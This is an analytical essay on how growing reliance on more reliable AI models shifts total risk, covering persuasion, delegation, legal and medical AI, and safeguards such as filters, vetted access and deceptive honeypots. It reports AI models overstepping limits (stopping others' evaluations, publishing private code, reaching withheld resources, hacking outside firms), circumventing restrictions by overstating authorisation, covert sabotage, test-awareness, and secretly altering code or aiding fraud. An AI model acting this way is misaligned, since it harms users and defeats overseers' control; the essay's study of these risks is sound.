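A persuasive model can also raise money for a good cause. In the study with expert persuaders, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to either an AI or a professional fundraiser. The AI, which was told to give concrete facts about what donations achieve, raised the average gift by 21 pence, while the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence.

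In many disputes, neither side is the true one. Someone can argue accurately for higher taxes or for lower ones, and more accurate models won't settle which is better. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that listeners could end up better informed, depending on what they would have heard otherwise. Much ordinary political advocacy is selective or misleading too. Some of the models in their study were more accurate than the human persuaders, and others were far less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues also worry that influence could pass to whoever can afford the best persuaders, or to the companies that decide which positions their models will argue for. Even if its claims are accurate, a campaign with a much better model than its opponents could win an argument that evenly matched models would have left unsettled.

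The size of any such advantage is uncertain, because people in these experiments were paid to take part and the effects faded. When the researchers followed up five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders no longer had a detectable effect. One conversation may therefore matter little in the long run. But people who use a chatbot every day have hundreds of conversations a year, and the researchers didn't test whether repeated conversations would make the effect last.

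## How reliability changes what people hand over to AI

People who trust a model to tidy a paragraph may later trust it with a whole report, and eventually with their company's servers. Even if the model fails less often on each task, total harm rises if the number of tasks, or the damage a failure can do, grows faster than the failure rate falls.

### More tasks and fewer failures per task

Suppose a company gives a model 1,000 tasks a year, and 5% of them end in a failure that nobody catches. A better model cuts that share to 1%, even with people checking less. The company is so pleased that it hands over 10,000 tasks a year, and the number of uncaught failures rises from 50 to 100.

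| | Old model | New model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,000 | 10,000 | 10 times as many |
| Uncaught failures | 50 | 100 | Twice as many |
| Successful tasks | 950 | 9,900 | 10.4 times as many |
| Failures per 100 successes | 5.3 | 1.0 | About a fifth |

Failures became five times rarer, so total harm would have fallen if the number of tasks had grown less than fivefold. Higher stakes raise total harm just as more tasks do. If each failure used to cost $100 and now costs $200, because the company has moved on to more important work, the average harm per task falls from $5 to $2 while total harm rises from $5,000 to $20,000.

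An employee deciding whether to give the model a task needs to know how often it fails at that kind of task. An insurer that pays for the damage needs to know the total. Someone weighing the harm against the benefit can use the number of failures per success.

Whether the better model made the world safer depends on what would have happened to the other 9,000 tasks without it, which these figures don't show. If employees used to do those tasks and made uncaught mistakes in 3% of them, that was 270 failures on top of the old model's 50, so the switch cuts the total from 320 to 100. If nobody used to do them, the switch adds 50 failures and 8,950 successes, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each failure does and who suffers it.

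### When the average hides a disaster

Suppose one task in a million leads to a loss of $10 million. The average loss is then $10 per task, ten times the average loss from a 1% chance of losing $100. But a company that tests the model on 10,000 tasks has a 99% chance of never seeing such a loss. If it then runs a million tasks in the first year, it has a 63% chance of at least one.

A test with no failures is weak evidence about rare failures. After 10,000 tasks without a disaster, the true disaster rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 3,300 tasks.

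Very large losses also do damage that an average leaves out. A company that can absorb a hundred losses of $100,000 over ten years may not survive a single loss of $10 million. If thousands of companies use the same model, they may all suffer the same failure in the same week, leaving nobody with staff to spare for repairs. Anyone estimating total risk has to estimate such losses separately, even though there may be little data on them.

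### What drivers did with safer cars

Economists have argued for fifty years about *risk compensation*, the idea that people respond to safety improvements by taking more risks. In *The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation*, Sam Peltzman (1975) examined US rules that required seat belts and other safety devices in new cars. Engineering studies implied that road deaths would have been 20% higher without the devices. Peltzman concluded that other effects, including more dangerous driving, had cancelled out virtually the whole benefit. His figures over time suggested that the rules saved some people inside cars but led to more pedestrian deaths and more non-fatal accidents.

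Later studies disagree about the size of the effect. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Einav, 2003) found that seat belts reduced deaths, though by less than the US government had estimated, and found no significant evidence that belts made people drive carelessly. *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data* (Winston, Maheshri and Mannering, 2006) found that airbags and antilock brakes had no significant effect on collisions or injuries, and suggested that drivers had traded the extra safety for faster trips. *Automobile Safety Regulation and the Incentive to Drive Recklessly* (Sobel and Nesbit, 2007) found that professional racing drivers drove more recklessly in safer cars, but not enough to cancel out the benefit.

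So behaviour offsets between none and nearly all of the gain, depending on the device and the study. In the company example, the better model would have prevented 40 of the 50 failures if the workload had stayed the same. Instead, failures rose by 50, an offset of 225%. None of these car studies found an offset close to that large.

The car studies may be a poor guide to how far AI use will grow, because drivers have only so many hours to drive, whereas a company can run ten times as many AI tasks without hiring anyone. They may be a better guide to how people behave within a single task, though the direct evidence on that is mixed. In the experiment by Jones and colleagues, people adjusted their trust to an assistant's record only when they found out which of its answers were right.

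Someone who hands more work to a model saves time, but its failures may hurt a customer or a stranger. Peltzman similarly argued that safety features lead drivers to take more risks, which endangers pedestrians.

### The best-aligned model and the greatest risk

In April 2026 Anthropic called Claude Mythos Preview its best-aligned model by a significant margin, meaning that the model came closest to behaving as the company intended. Anthropic also judged that the model probably posed the greatest alignment-related risk of any it had released. It compared the model to a skilled mountain guide, who may be more careful than a novice but still put clients in more danger, because clients hire skilled guides for harder climbs in more remote places.

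As a made-up example, suppose a novice guide has a serious accident on 1 in 1,000 easy climbs and an expert on 1 in 2,000. If the expert mainly leads climbs that are ten times as dangerous, clients have an accident on 1 in 200 of those climbs. But for a client who would have attempted a hard climb with the novice anyway, the expert halves the risk from 1 in 100 to 1 in 200.

Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, object that the mountaineering comparison makes the risk sound voluntary. They think people depend on AI more as passengers depend on an aircraft than as clients who can choose not to climb. Their objection doesn't change how the risk is calculated, but it does affect who has agreed to the greater risk. A bank's customers, for example, don't choose how much of its software a model maintains.

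Anthropic gives three reasons why a more capable model can be riskier. It can do more damage when it does something wrong, its methods are harder for an ordinary user to follow, and people have good reason to give it more freedom and watch it less. As one such model proved reliable, Anthropic's own staff used it more widely, often with greater powers and less human involvement than earlier models.

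They also recorded a few dozen significant incidents, nearly all with earlier versions of the model. In one, a researcher asked it to stop a single evaluation that was no longer useful. It stopped all similar evaluations, including other people's, despite specific warnings to be careful. In another, it published internal code that the user wanted to keep private.

Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) rates the overall risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". In June, Anthropic rated Claude Sonnet 5 similarly relative to earlier Sonnet models, although Sonnet 5 wasn't its most capable model. These ratings are judgements, and nobody has counted enough serious harms to check them.

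The update covers models that take actions they plainly shouldn't, in a way that makes a later disaster more likely. It deliberately excludes honest mistakes and intentional misuse, so a wrong figure in a report doesn't add to this risk, however much damage it does. Anthropic would consider such a disaster very unlikely to result from models that couldn't reliably carry out complex technical work and that people reviewed closely. The argument is therefore much more about reliability than about accuracy.

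In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks it's a mistake for Anthropic's definition to leave out incidental harm. He cites a point by Nate Soares, who writes on AI risk, that a model can create a dangerous situation just by being sloppy, for instance by starting other AI agents carelessly. If so, greater accuracy would remove some of the danger that the definition excludes.

### Why the rating rose in August

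In its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The report covers Claude Mythos 5 and an unreleased model called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff were using both models heavily for coding, data generation and autonomous work. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) adds that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code that went into the company's products.

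Anthropic explained in September that it had raised the rating because recent incidents in cybersecurity tests had made it less certain of its estimate. It thought its arguments probably still supported the lower rating. The change therefore doesn't show that wider use had made the models more dangerous, and doesn't confirm the April statement that more delegation leads to more risk.

In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), members of Congress describe three cases in which Anthropic's models hacked outside companies without Anthropic knowing. In a follow-up letter, the office says that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and asks whether the company can confirm that these three cases are the only ones.

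Three cases in 141,006 runs is about 1 in 47,000. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1 in 16,000 to 1 in 230,000, assuming the runs were independent and the review missed nothing. At 1 in 47,000, a million similar runs would produce about 21 cases. These were tests of hacking ability, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary office work. But it shows that a failure can be too rare for most tests to find and still happen repeatedly in large-scale use.

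thezvi stresses that Anthropic found the cases only in a later review, prompted by events at OpenAI. That weakens any argument that a model is safe because nobody has noticed it doing something terrible.

Rare misbehaviour also continued in newer models. Anthropic caught Mythos 5.1 getting around restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored outputs, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. A rate just below that limit would still produce almost 10,000 cases in 100 million outputs. Most would presumably be minor, and Anthropic kept its overall rating at "low".

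### How much of the risk comes from access

Anthropic's comparison combines effects that a hypothetical case can separate. Suppose an old model takes 10 seriously unwanted actions per million tasks, each doing $10,000 of damage on average, and a better-aligned model takes four.

| Situation | Expected damage |
|---|---|
| Old model, 1 million tasks | $100,000 |
| New model, same skill and powers | $40,000 |
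| New model, skill doubles the damage per action | $80,000 |
| New model, wider powers triple the damage again | $240,000 |
| New model, wider powers and 5 million tasks | $1.2 million |

In this example, someone who switched to the new model and changed nothing else would face less risk, even though the model's greater skill doubles the damage it can do. Risk rises only when people give the model wider powers, and it rises further as they use it more.

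Anthropic describes Mythos Preview in much the same way. On every test that isolated how the model tends to behave, all the versions Anthropic used seemed less risky than Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic attributes the added risk to the model's greater capabilities and the new uses they allow. The incident with the evaluations fits this explanation, since a model without permission to stop other people's work couldn't have stopped it by accident.

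However, skill and access aren't fully separate. In several cases, earlier versions of Mythos Preview reached resources that Anthropic had deliberately withheld. A capable enough model can gain access it wasn't given, so withholding access may remove less of the risk than the table suggests.

It's also uncertain how much the model's behaviour improved. Verma and Tkeshelashvili point to tests by the UK AI Security Institute that placed Mythos Preview partway through an act of sabotage. It continued twice as often as its predecessors, usually covertly, though it didn't start sabotage on its own in the institute's tests. They also report that in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behaviour tests, the model privately considered whether it was being tested. If models behave better when they suspect a test, the fall from ten unwanted actions to four could be smaller in real use, or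 might not exist.

Access to models of this class has widened quickly. In April Anthropic urged the few partners with access to Mythos Preview not to use it where a reckless action could cause harm that was hard to reverse. Two months later it released a model of the same class, Fable 5, to everyone, with safeguards that pass requests on some sensitive topics to a weaker model (Anthropic, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). Those safeguards mainly target misuse and do little to prevent recklessness in ordinary jobs. Fable 5's lead over Anthropic's other models was largest on long and complex tasks, which gives customers a reason to hand those tasks over to it. By November its successor, Fable 5.2, cost a fifth less.

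Most of the increase in risk that Anthropic describes therefore seems to come from what the model can do and what people let it do. Better behaviour contributes indirectly, by making people comfortable letting it do more.

### Scattered failures and consistent ones

If a model is pursuing the wrong aim, reliability also makes it more likely to complete a harmful plan. Random mistakes would probably spoil the plan, just as one mistake can end a long cyberattack.

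It therefore matters whether the failures that remain in stronger models are random. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Hot Mess of AI* by giving models the same tasks repeatedly and comparing their errors. Statisticians call the error *bias* when a model is wrong in the same way each time and *variance* when its answers scatter. The researchers measured the share of total error that came from variance.

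The longer models spent reasoning and acting, the more their failures varied. The effect of model size differed between experiments, but in several, larger models' failures varied more than those of smaller models. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a bad goal.

Consistent errors can add up to far more than scattered ones. Suppose a model sets 10,000 prices and gets each one wrong by $1. If each price is as likely to be too high as too low, the errors mostly cancel out, and the total is typically off by about $100. If every price is too high, customers pay $10,000 too much. But many harms don't cancel out. Accidentally deleting one company's records does nothing to restore another's, so scattered failures can be just as harmful as consistent ones.

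In case studies from July 2026, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues describe failures that look much more purposeful. In simulated jobs, leading models secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud, and mislabelled transcripts to influence what happened later. The researchers designed the scenarios to be high-stakes, so the cases show what models can do but not how often they do it. The cases don't conflict with the findings on scatter, which concern shares of error across many attempts. A model's failures can be mostly random even if it occasionally carries out a harmful plan competently.

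Neither description fully fits the incidents with Mythos Preview. The model consistently pursued the task its user had set, but ignored limits that any sensible employee would have respected. Anthropic is fairly confident that no version was pursuing a hidden goal. The model's persistence still made things worse, because a weaker model would have given up when it hit an obstacle.

### Invented cases in court

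Court filings offer a rough test of whether growing use of AI can increase the total number of errors even as error rates fall. Made-up citations became a well-known problem in 2023, when lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York injury case, cited decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000. Lawyers have had reason to know about the danger since then.

Models have improved at legal questions too. In *Large Legal Fictions* (2024), Dahl, Magesh and colleagues asked models specific questions about US federal court cases and found that GPT-4 hallucinated 58% of the time and Llama 2 88%. In *Hallucination-Free?*, a later study of specialist legal research tools, Magesh and colleagues found rates of 17% to 33%. The two tests aren't directly comparable. Many of these errors were also false statements about real cases. But the newest general models almost never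 cite works that don't exist, at least in Queen's test.

The number of known cases went the other way. The tracker that Voss describes gained about 1,400 US cases in the year to June 2026, seven times as many as in all the years before. That number depends on several things besides how often models invent citations:

*recorded cases = filings written with AI × share with an invented citation × share that nobody corrects × share that reach the tracker*

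The table shows how much AI use in filings would have had to grow to produce a sevenfold rise if people had kept correcting the same share of invented citations.

| Rate of invented citations | Share that reach the tracker | Growth in AI use needed |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | Unchanged | 7 times |
| Halved | Doubled | 7 times |
| Down 80% | Doubled | 17.5 times |
| Down 80% | Unchanged | 35 times |

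A 35-fold increase in one year is hard to believe, and even 17.5-fold seems high. If models did become so much better, something else must have contributed. Judges and opposing lawyers may now catch several times as many fakes, and some filings are months old by the time a court rules on them. Some people still use old or free models, including people who represent themselves and have nobody to check their work. Others may have stopped looking up citations.

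The tracker is good evidence that better models didn't end the problem, but it can't show whether the true number of invented citations rose. Checking every citation in a random sample of filings from each year could settle that. The check would also need to count real cases that a filing describes wrongly, because the tracker's count could start to fall while judges still read plenty of false claims about real law.

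A count of bad filings also leaves out the good ones, which no tracker records. For example, a tenant who can't afford a lawyer may use a model to write a sound reply to an eviction notice.

### What doctors gain and what they forget

Medicine has better evidence on both sides, because researchers can compare patients whose doctors had AI with patients whose doctors didn't.

A Swedish trial tested handing over part of breast screening to AI. Normally two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software scored the images first, then one radiologist read most of them and two read those with the highest risk. Among more than 105,000 women, screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without (Hernström et al., 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial*). Radiologists did 44% fewer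 readings with AI.

Some cancers found by screening would never have caused symptoms, so finding more isn't always a benefit. The number of cancers that turn up between screening rounds is a better sign of how many were missed. Gommers and colleagues (2026) found 1.55 of these per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the group without AI (*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading without AI in the MASAI study*). That difference could be chance, but the trial was designed to show that AI-supported screening was no worse, and it did. Handing nearly half of the reading to AI apparently didn't harm patients.

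A language model has also reduced errors in everyday care. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) covers 39,849 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi. Some clinicians had a tool that read their notes during the visit and warned them of possible mistakes. Independent doctors who reviewed a sample of visits found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool. Patients in the two groups were about equally likely to say they had recovered, so a benefit to health remains unproven. OpenAI, which made the underlying model, took part in the study.

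The Nairobi clinicians kept making the decisions themselves, and they triggered fewer serious warnings as the study went on, which suggests that they were learning from the tool. Other doctors seem to have lost skill. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI at four Polish centres, before and after doctors there became used to software that highlights growths in the bowel. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

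The study wasn't randomised, so a change in patients or workload may explain some of the fall. It also covered only a few months, and the doctors were experienced, so it can't show what happens to people who train with AI from the start. But the fall fits Bainbridge's old warning that operators lose skills they stop practising.

Whether patients gain overall depends on how often the AI is on. In the 21 randomised trials that Hassan and colleagues reviewed in *Real-Time Computer-Aided Detection of Colorectal Neoplasia During Colonoscopy* (2023), doctors found adenomas in 44.0% of patients examined with such software and 35.9% of those examined without it, a gain of about 8 percentage points. A hospital that gained 8 points with the software on and lost 6 with it off would find adenomas in more patients overall if it used the software in more than about 43% of colonoscopies. This estimate combines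 results from very different hospitals, and the Polish centres' own results with AI were less impressive than those in the trials.

A hospital that used the software for every patient would easily pass that threshold. It would also be the most vulnerable if the software stopped working, because its doctors would have had the least recent practice without it.

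## What can replace the protection that errors gave

A hospital that fears its doctors will lose their skills can have them work without the software on some days, rather than ask for less accurate software. But a less accurate model does give some protection against deliberate misuse, so a developer might consider leaving the errors in.

### Leaving the errors in

General inaccuracy is a poor safeguard, because a model that gives wrong answers to attackers also gives wrong answers to everyone else. If one user in 10,000 is malicious, 9,999 honest people put up with mistakes that might hinder one attacker.

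Attackers can also work around random mistakes. If a model answers a question correctly 80% of the time and its errors are independent, someone who asks five times and takes the majority answer will be right at least 94% of the time. An expert may not need to repeat the question.

The protection can also disappear without anyone deciding to remove it. Training a model to write better code for paying customers also removes the mistakes that used to stall intruders. In biology, Rodriguez and colleagues found that models' laboratory advice became more accurate within about a year.

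The best case for leaving errors in is that it gives defenders more time. If an accurate model arrives six months later, companies have six more months to patch their systems, and sellers of synthetic DNA have as long to improve how they screen orders. That could matter a lot if a defence is nearly ready. But one developer's delay ends when a competitor releases an equally accurate model, and it also slows defenders, who need accurate models to find their own weaknesses. Giving defenders the better model first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing, delays only the attackers.

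### Five ways to withhold help

Developers have more precise options, which try to make a model less useful only for dangerous purposes.

| Measure | How it works | Who bears the cost | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Honest users with similar questions | Attackers reword the request |
| Visible fallback | A weaker model answers, and the user sees a notice | The same users, though they still get some help | Attackers reword the request, or the weaker model is good enough |
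| Vetted access | Only approved people can use the full model | Honest users without approval | Someone abuses or steals access, or steals the model |
| Removing training data | The model never learns the dangerous material | Everyone who works on that subject | Attackers supply the material themselves |
| Deliberately worse answers | The model misleads people it suspects | Honest users under suspicion, who don't know it | Attackers check the answers |

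Refusal and fallback usually depend on a *classifier*, a smaller AI system that flags requests or answers on restricted topics. If attackers are rare, even a very good classifier flags mostly honest people. Suppose 100 requests in a million are malicious, and a classifier catches 95 of them but also flags one honest request in 1,000. About 1,000 honest requests are then flagged, making up 91% of all flagged requests. The people who sent them can ask elsewhere after a refusal, and after a fallback they know they have a weaker answer. If the model misleads them instead, they may act on a bad answer.

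Fallback protects only to the extent that the second model is less capable than the first. Claude Fable 5 falls back to Claude Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity, and Anthropic's tests found that the two performed about equally well on cybersecurity tasks. That is the intended result, but it also means that an attacker gets the full capability of Opus 4.8. The fallback model can also improve. Anthropic sends flagged biology requests to its latest Opus model, so the people who make those requests get better help with each new release.

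Vetting spares approved users most of the trouble that safeguards cause. OpenAI acknowledges that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers with good aims, and its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* offers selected institutions a less restricted service. But the full model has to exist for approved people to use it. Anthropic thinks a highly sophisticated state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of getting access to Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for example by stealing the model.

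Filters can also fail while the model stays where it is. The US government said it had found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic launches Claude Science for pharma researchers*. An export ban followed, then ended amid reports that Anthropic had added protections.

### Models that never learned the material

Filters and lists of approved users can't protect an open-weight model once people have downloaded it. Removing dangerous material from the training data still works, at least for a while. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes language models trained without text on biology that could be used for good or harm. The models had little knowledge of topics related to biological threats, and their general abilities didn't suffer. They also resisted attempts to restore the knowledge with up to 10,000 steps of further training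 on 300 million *tokens* (words or parts of words).

An attacker may still be able to give such a model the missing papers to read. The model may also fill the gap in its knowledge by making things up, in which case the developer has in effect chosen the subject on which it will be inaccurate. Confining errors to one subject is much better than having them in every subject, but it doesn't help an honest virologist.

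There is less evidence on how well filtering training data works for models trained on genetic sequences or proteins instead of text. Developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms from the training data for Evo 2, one such model. Others later improved some of its risky abilities by training it on those genomes, according to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026). Nobody knows how well Evo 2 would have performed without this filtering, so it's hard to say how much it achieved.

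The same paper describes an alternative in which developers confine the dangerous knowledge to a small part of the model during training. They then give trusted users the complete model and everybody else a safer version with that part removed. The virologist can still use the complete model, but keeping it brings back the risk that somebody steals it.

### Lying to attackers

Some researchers have tried to recreate the protection that errors gave by producing errors on purpose, but only for attackers. *HoneyTrap* (2026) presents a system in which one AI component gives a suspected attacker overlong, vague answers that sound professional but contain nothing useful. The answers are meant to keep the attacker busy by making success seem close. *Proactive defense against LLM Jailbreak* (2025) presents a defense that fakes success instead. In one example, the model returns a string of codes that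 supposedly hides the instructions the attacker wanted. The string is harmless, but an attacker who believes it contains the instructions has no reason to try another wording.

Defenders can set similar traps in their own software. RedHerring, a system from *Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (2026), plants decoy flaws in a program, each written in the style of the surrounding code. An attacker's AI must either spend effort checking each decoy separately or report it without proof, which makes its list of flaws less reliable. Attackers then face the kind of trouble that invented flaws caused curl's maintainers. Honest researchers who scan the program might also fall for the decoys, unless its owner warns them.

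One advantage of a fake answer over a refusal is that it makes it harder for an attacker to tell which attempts worked. Suppose each rewording of a request has a 10% chance of getting past a filter. After 20 tries, the attacker has an 88% chance of at least one success. If the filter refuses openly, the attacker can see which tries succeeded. If it gives fake answers instead, the attacker has 20 plausible answers, of which about two are real, and has to find out which. An expert may do that quickly, but a novice may not be able to do it at all.

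### The hidden limits in Claude Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic, a leading AI developer, released Claude Fable 5 to the general public with hidden limits. Anthropic explained in one paragraph of the 319-page *system card*, a document about the model's abilities and safety, that Fable would give weaker help with "frontier LLM development", such as building the systems that train large language models or designing AI chips. Users would see a notice when the model limited its help with biology or cybersecurity, but not when it did so with this work.

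The programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026) quoted the paragraph the next day. According to his quotation, Anthropic might change the user's prompt, adjust the model's internal activity while it ran, or give the model a small amount of extra training. The company estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

Those figures are small overall, but if the affected organisations produced 0.1% of all traffic, the limits would have touched about 30% of their requests.

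Anthropic's stated reason was that Fable could speed up other developers who build equally risky systems without equal safeguards. Anthropic's terms already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but the company argued that the terms wouldn't stop the people most willing to break them.

The objections came within hours, some from people who usually side with Anthropic on safety. Goldman (2026) reports several in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, called it appalling to lose access to the best models for his work in an underhand way. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the secrecy greatly strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI pointed out that Anthropic would keep using its best model for frontier research,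 so the frontier would still advance while the imbalance of power grew. Behnam Neyshabur, formerly of Anthropic, worried about researchers whose work on cancer or Alzheimer's disease involves developing AI.

Howard's and Neyshabur's objections would also apply to a disclosed restriction, but Lambert objected mainly to the secrecy. His longer critique, Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, calls the visible biology and cybersecurity filters potentially frustrating but within Anthropic's rights, and treats the hidden limits as the damaging part.

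Anthropic backed down almost immediately. By 10 June it had told Fortune that it would make the limits visible, and it apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It published a revised system card on 11 June. Flagged requests would now go to Opus 4.8, with a notice each time. Willison welcomed the change but wanted Anthropic to drop the restriction altogether.

### Honesty, false alarms and deterrence

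Willison (2026) also quotes Anthropic's defence of its first choice, a hidden filter, which was that it could cause fewer false alarms. Anthropic argued that people can probe a visible filter to find out what triggers it, so the filter has to be robust, and making it robust takes time. A hidden filter can be narrower and so interfere with fewer honest users. Anthropic warned that users might see more false alarms once the filter was visible.

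This is a serious argument, but it covers only the people the filter stops. Hidden limits also affect people who suspect them. Suppose Fable gave ordinary wrong answers to 5% of requests. Out of 10,000 requests, 500 would go wrong by accident and about three because of the limits. A researcher who got a bad answer couldn't tell which cause was responsible and might reasonably suspect the wrong one. The system card also lists the risk that a misbehaving model might undermine research at other AI companies. If Anthropic had secretly weakened some answers, such a model would have been harder for those companies to notice.

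Hidden limits were also poorly suited to their targets. They work best on people who can't judge an answer, and people who build frontier models are experts who can test code and compare it with another model's. A subtle flaw in a long training run might still have cost such a team a lot of money, but Anthropic had announced the limits publicly, so any competent rival would have known to check for flaws.

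The announcement may have deterred some misuse, since people who know that a model might mislead them have less reason to rely on it. But honest users then have less reason to rely on it too. A company that kept quiet would avoid this problem until someone found out, after which the problem would be much worse.

Deception is easier to justify where misjudging the user does little damage. Someone wrongly given a meaningless string of codes loses a few minutes, but false information about a toxin could lead a doctor to harm a patient.

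### A filter that blocked almost all of biology

Anthropic took the opposite approach with biology, using a visible, very broad filter. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Anthropic, 7 August 2026) says that the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. It expected this to frustrate honest users, but a more precise filter would have delayed the whole model by weeks or months.

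Questions about biology are hard to filter because good and harmful work can look the same. To make a live vaccine, scientists must grow the germ that it protects against. The blood-pressure drug captopril came from research on the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. A filter that blocks questions about toxins would also block that research, and an attacker can present dangerous work as a search for a cure.

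After the launch, Anthropic rewrote the rules the classifier learns from, asked experts to comment on them, and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks then fell by about 85% in the company's tests. If the mix of requests stayed the same, at least 85 of every 100 biology fallbacks at launch were on questions that Anthropic was now willing to let Fable answer, such as what a lab result means.

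That may overstate the improvement. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, a later announcement, describes the 85% more narrowly, as a fall in fallbacks on harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine. Neither announcement gives the share of harmful requests that get past the new filter. Anthropic says only that the filter still generally catches harmful requests.

According to launch figures that Interconnects quotes, filters triggered no fallback in more than 95% of Fable sessions. But the remaining sessions must have included those of nearly every professional biologist, and the August update did little for them. Requests involving virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to an Opus model, so professionals can't use Fable for research or drug development.

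Anthropic's crop-disease exercise suggests how much biologists who have to use Opus could be missing. The plans produced with Mythos 5 took 16 hours, and graders estimated that the same work would have taken 72.5 working days on average without AI. Biologists using Opus lose only part of that saving, because Opus helps too.

Vetted access is supposed to replace the protection that errors gave. Anthropic set up a programme for life scientists with the US government. It had enrolled the first participants by the time it released Mythos 5.1, which only US organisations could use at first. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* invites life scientists to apply. Researchers in small laboratories outside the US may have to wait longest.

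In cybersecurity, Anthropic changed what its model is allowed to do as well as defining the limit more precisely. Fable 5.1 is allowed to look for flaws in software but not to write code that exploits them. This and other changes have led to about 60% fewer interventions per session for Claude Code users. The limit is sensible because defenders can fix a flaw as soon as they know about it, while an attacker still has to turn it into a working break-in.

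### Getting people to check

Filters do nothing about misplaced trust, where a well-meaning user believes a wrong answer. A general warning is of limited use because most people have already heard it, and it doesn't tell them which answer to check. In *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,503 people in the US and found that awareness of AI mistakes was high. Many said they checked answers, for instance against other websites, though people may well overstate how often they do this.

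A model's stated confidence could help people decide which answers to check, but only if it is lower when the model is wrong. Xu and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's confidence was similar for right and wrong answers. The model alone got 68.9% of their questions right, and letting people decide when its confidence was low raised this to only 69.3%. People were right and the model wrong on 8.9% of the questions, so always choosing correctly between the two would have raised accuracy to 77.8%, a gain more than twenty times as large.

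Explanations have a mixed record too. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, cites five studies with 731 people in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. So explaining a sum might help, while explaining a long legal argument might just make a wrong answer more convincing.

Another approach is to use *cognitive forcing functions*, which make people think before they can accept the AI's advice. A doctor might have to enter a diagnosis before seeing the software's, or give a reason why the software could be wrong. In one-off decisions, these measures have reduced over-reliance more consistently than explanations have. But *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the most effective versions were often the ones people found most frustrating or cumbersome,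 so an office could easily drop them after a month.

These measures don't always work, either. Three such measures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI advice on 373 people who judged whether psychiatric patients might become violent. The measures did worst with people who don't much enjoy thinking hard, who may need help most. Money recovered less than half of the lost accuracy in the experiments by Marcoccia and colleagues.

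### Planting errors on purpose

Real threats are rare in airport baggage, so airports add false ones. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software, required in many countries, that inserts pictures of guns, knives or bombs into the X-ray images of real bags. When screeners spot a false threat, the system tells them immediately that it was a test, and those who miss too many have to retrain. Some of the pictures look unrealistic, which may make the test too easy.

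*Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In the first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls in 250 real images, only 10% of which contained a T. When the researchers added 50 extra images with feedback, the students found more of the real targets without raising more false alarms. Besides the time they spent on the extra images, they took about 8% longer to decide that a real image contained no target.

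The benefit was clearer in a later experiment, where 32 students found 75.6% of the real targets when planted ones were added, compared with 68.0% without them. They missed about a quarter fewer real targets but had to inspect a third more images.

Planted targets help only if they resemble the real ones. When students looked for both Ts and Os and every planted target was a T, they got much better at finding Ts (an effect size of 0.82, where 0.8 counts as large) and no better at finding Os. Eye-tracking suggested this was because students looked first at shapes similar to the planted letter, rather than searching more thoroughly. By the same logic, planting invented references in a chatbot's answers would train people to spot an error that the newest models almost never make, and might draw their attention away from real studies that the model has misreported.

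An attempt to apply the idea to breast screening went badly. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* compared two readers per image with one reader who also saw many planted targets, which kept the workload about the same. The readers were mostly students looking at simulated tumours. The planted targets probably helped them find more of the real ones, but false alarms almost tripled, to about 20%. In a simpler version with letters, planted targets also increased the time people took to decide that an image was clear from 13.5 to 22.8 seconds. The researchers advised against a clinical trial.

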